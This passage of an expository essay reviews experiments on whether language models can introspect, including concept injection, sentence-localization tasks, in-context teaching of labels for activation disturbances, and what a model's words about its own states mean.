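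The two parts of a successful report, noticing an injected pattern and naming its concept, are not equally strong evidence. Morris and Plunkett (2025) note in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that a pattern for bread may simply make a model more likely to say "bread", without the model registering anything about its own state. They consider noticing the injection much better evidence, since the concept of bread has nothing to do with being injected, although they later added a note that even this might not be safe. Lindsey had tested one alternative explanation, that the patterns made Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to any question, and found no such effect on unrelated questions.

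Other details in a model's report may be embellished. Opus 4.1 called one injected thought "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that the experiment did not verify this description. In another trial, with "ocean" injected, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Another experiment concerned the difference between saying something on purpose and saying it by accident. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's previous reply, where it made no sense. Opus 4.1 normally called this an accident, but if he had also injected the pattern for bread earlier, it accepted the word as intended. Its use of "intended" therefore depended on its internal state before the reply, much as a person's would. But Lindsey had supplied both the word and the state, so the model also attributed to itself something he had done.

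### What "injected thought" means to a model

Researchers and a model could agree on every trial in Lindsey's main experiment and still mean different things by "injected thought". The researchers use it to mean a change made directly to the activations, but a model might apply it to anything unusual. Both meanings lead to the same answers in this experiment, because the only unusual trials were those with an injection.

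Singh and colleagues distinguished between the readings by adding a third type of trial, in which they put an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt instead of changing the activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had roughly reproduced Claude's results in the original design, but they often labelled the new trials as injections too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two interventions apart. Llama mostly answered that there had been an injection, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

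For these models, the phrase seems to have meant something broader than the researchers intended, if it had a consistent meaning at all. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the version of Claude that Lindsey had used. Lindsey did find that Opus 4.1 could copy out a sentence and also name an unrelated concept he had injected while it read the sentence. This is some evidence that the model can separate thoughts from text, though the task is easier than working out where a strange thought came from.

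Other studies question whether a "yes" carries any information in smaller models. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked Llama 3.1 8B about injected thoughts and also asked it questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Injections made the model more likely to say "yes" to both kinds of question, by the same amount (a correlation of 0.999). Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found no general bias of this kind in the Qwen and Llama models they tested, but injections made the models say "yes" far more often to absurd questions close to the topic. They mainly found that models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the injected concept.

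Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence that a model's reports sometimes reflect which concept was injected. After they gave their Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9 per cent of injections, up from 0.3 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. With nine possible concepts, a perfect report would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, of information about which one was injected. The model's reports carried 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. That is too much for a general sense that something is wrong to explain, but still only a third of what perfect naming would convey.

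In many newer tests, researchers avoid yes-or-no answers by asking where the change was. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which one. They also trained a simple classifier to find the sentence from the model's activations.

| Stage of training | Classifier correct | Model correct |
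|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 37.2% | Not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The alteration left an obvious trace long before the model could answer the question, so learning to answer may have required only learning to use that trace. The finished model's accuracy also fell to 37.7 per cent when the researchers made the alteration at a different layer. Similarly, people can tell which of their fingers someone has touched, but this is little evidence that they know why they chose a washing machine.

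Hahami and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B directly on this kind of task, so their study is a small test of Perez and Long's idea. The model's average accuracy at finding the altered sentence among ten rose from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent. They report that the skill carried over to a task the model wasn't trained on, judging which of two sentences had been altered more strongly. But average accuracy on that task rose only from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The trained model did get every comparison right at the best settings, so some ability probably carried over, but much less reliably than one might infer from the 22-point gain.

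Sympathetic researchers reply that detection involves more than a crude alarm. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) found that open models detected anomalies through several interacting features. Suppressing the internal patterns behind refusals improved detection by about 50 per cent, which suggests that the models could detect more than they normally reported. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise argues that, before they answer, models process information about their internal state and regulate how they express it.

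These findings strengthen the case that the reports depend on internal states, but they don't show that the models understand "injected thought" as a person would. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. The rule could be perfectly accurate without representing anything as its own state. One way to test for understanding would be to see what a model does with the information. A person who learns that somebody has planted a thought in their mind will distrust the conclusions they drew from it. A model that means the same thing by "injected thought" should recheck the answers that the injection could have affected and leave the others alone.

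### Teaching and correcting a word for a state

If a child can learn that "hungry" was the wrong word for being tired, a system might learn to tell two of its own states apart in a similar way. The closest experiment is by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They disturbed a model's activations in one of two ways while it read a sentence. "Dropout" sets some activations to zero at random, and "noise" adds a small random amount to each. Neither is related to a topic such as bread.

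Qwen3-32B had some grasp of the words without being taught them, but it strongly favoured "dropout". At the highest strengths, it answered "dropout" in 99.2 per cent of dropout trials but also in 84.5 per cent of noise trials, for an overall accuracy of only 57 per cent. Counting the first as hits and the second as false alarms gives a sensitivity of about 1.4, compared with almost 0 at the lowest strengths, so the model could partly tell the states apart. When the researchers instead used the labels "masking" and "jitter", which have similar meanings, the model had little initial preference and correctly identified up to 89.6 per cent of noise trials. Unrelated labels such as "rotation" and "permutation" showed no such pattern.

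Fornasiere and colleagues then taught several models with labelled examples in the conversation. After nine pairs of examples, Qwen3-32B identified the disturbance in new sentences with over 70 per cent accuracy. It learned less well when they swapped the two labels, but when the labels were "X" and "Y", swapping them made little difference. In a later version of the study, they found the same resistance to wrong labels in the newer Qwen3.8-27B. This resembles resisting a false correction, which is one of the checks on an ordinary repair.

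OLMo 3.1 32B apparently learned that "dropout" meant "strongly disturbed". Its accuracy was up to 75 per cent when dropout was strong and noise was weak, but as low as 25 per cent when their strengths were reversed. A teacher who used only strong dropout and weak noise would have wrongly thought that it understood the word.

That mistake would have been a good one to try repairing, but the researchers didn't. They could have told OLMo that strength was irrelevant, or shown it weak dropout beside strong noise, and then tested it on new sentences and strengths. To find out whether it kept the correction, they would also have had to change the subject and return to the topic later. *Counterfactual Self Reports Not Well Posed* (2026) suggests another useful test, changing the examples in the prompt while keeping the internal state the same. If the report changes with the examples, the label depends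 on the prompt rather than the state.

Teaching can also change the model itself. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to a model's vocabulary and trained only those words' representations on examples of a behaviour such as flattery. They then asked the model what each word meant and tested whether putting the model's definition in a prompt produced the same behaviour.

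This test checks a definition only by how the model uses it. Some definitions contained "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to a human reader but have the same effect on the model as the word being defined. Such a definition passes the test even though the person reading it has learned nothing. To show shared meaning, a person would also have to read the definition and correctly predict which new replies the word would produce.

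### Shared words and experience

A sceptic can accept nearly all of these results and still conclude that models attach human phrases to a few internal signals. The experiments mostly use artificial disturbances, and success at detecting them doesn't carry over to ordinary talk about feelings. Aoki and colleagues found that four Llama and Qwen models could not reliably control a hidden state while repeating the same sentence, even when they received a score after each of 50 attempts.

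Researchers can inspect a model's internals, which supports the view that its words about its own states could have meaning. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that an experimenter can set a specific representation in a model whose weights are available and then ask the model about it, which isn't possible with a person. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes representations found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that track how good or bad a situation is and influence what the model does. If the model's use of "uncomfortable" reliably tracked one of these representations in new situations, the word would have something to refer to.

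But to justify calling a pattern of numbers inside the system "discomfort", researchers would have to show that it arises from the kinds of things that make people uncomfortable, and that it leads the system to avoid or object to them. Examining the system's internals therefore doesn't remove the need for observable causes and effects. On present evidence, the sympathetic reading is stronger for "uncertain" and for words about preferences, and the sceptical reading is stronger for "uncomfortable".

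Neither reading settles whether the system experiences anything, a question Lindsey explicitly sets aside. A newborn can presumably feel pain without having a word for it, and people with a rare condition that prevents them from feeling pain can learn the word and use it correctly about others. If one of them said "I'm in pain", the sentence would have its usual meaning but be false. An AI system's "I'm uncomfortable" could be false in the same way even if both parties understood it.

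The manager can make progress without answering that question by asking the assistant what would need to change for it to be comfortable sending the heating figures. Suppose it suggests removing the tenants' names. If the manager removes them and the assistant sends the figures without objecting again, "uncomfortable" was probably a warning about privacy. The manager could test this by including tenants' names in a different document, without drawing attention to them, and seeing whether the assistant uses the word again.
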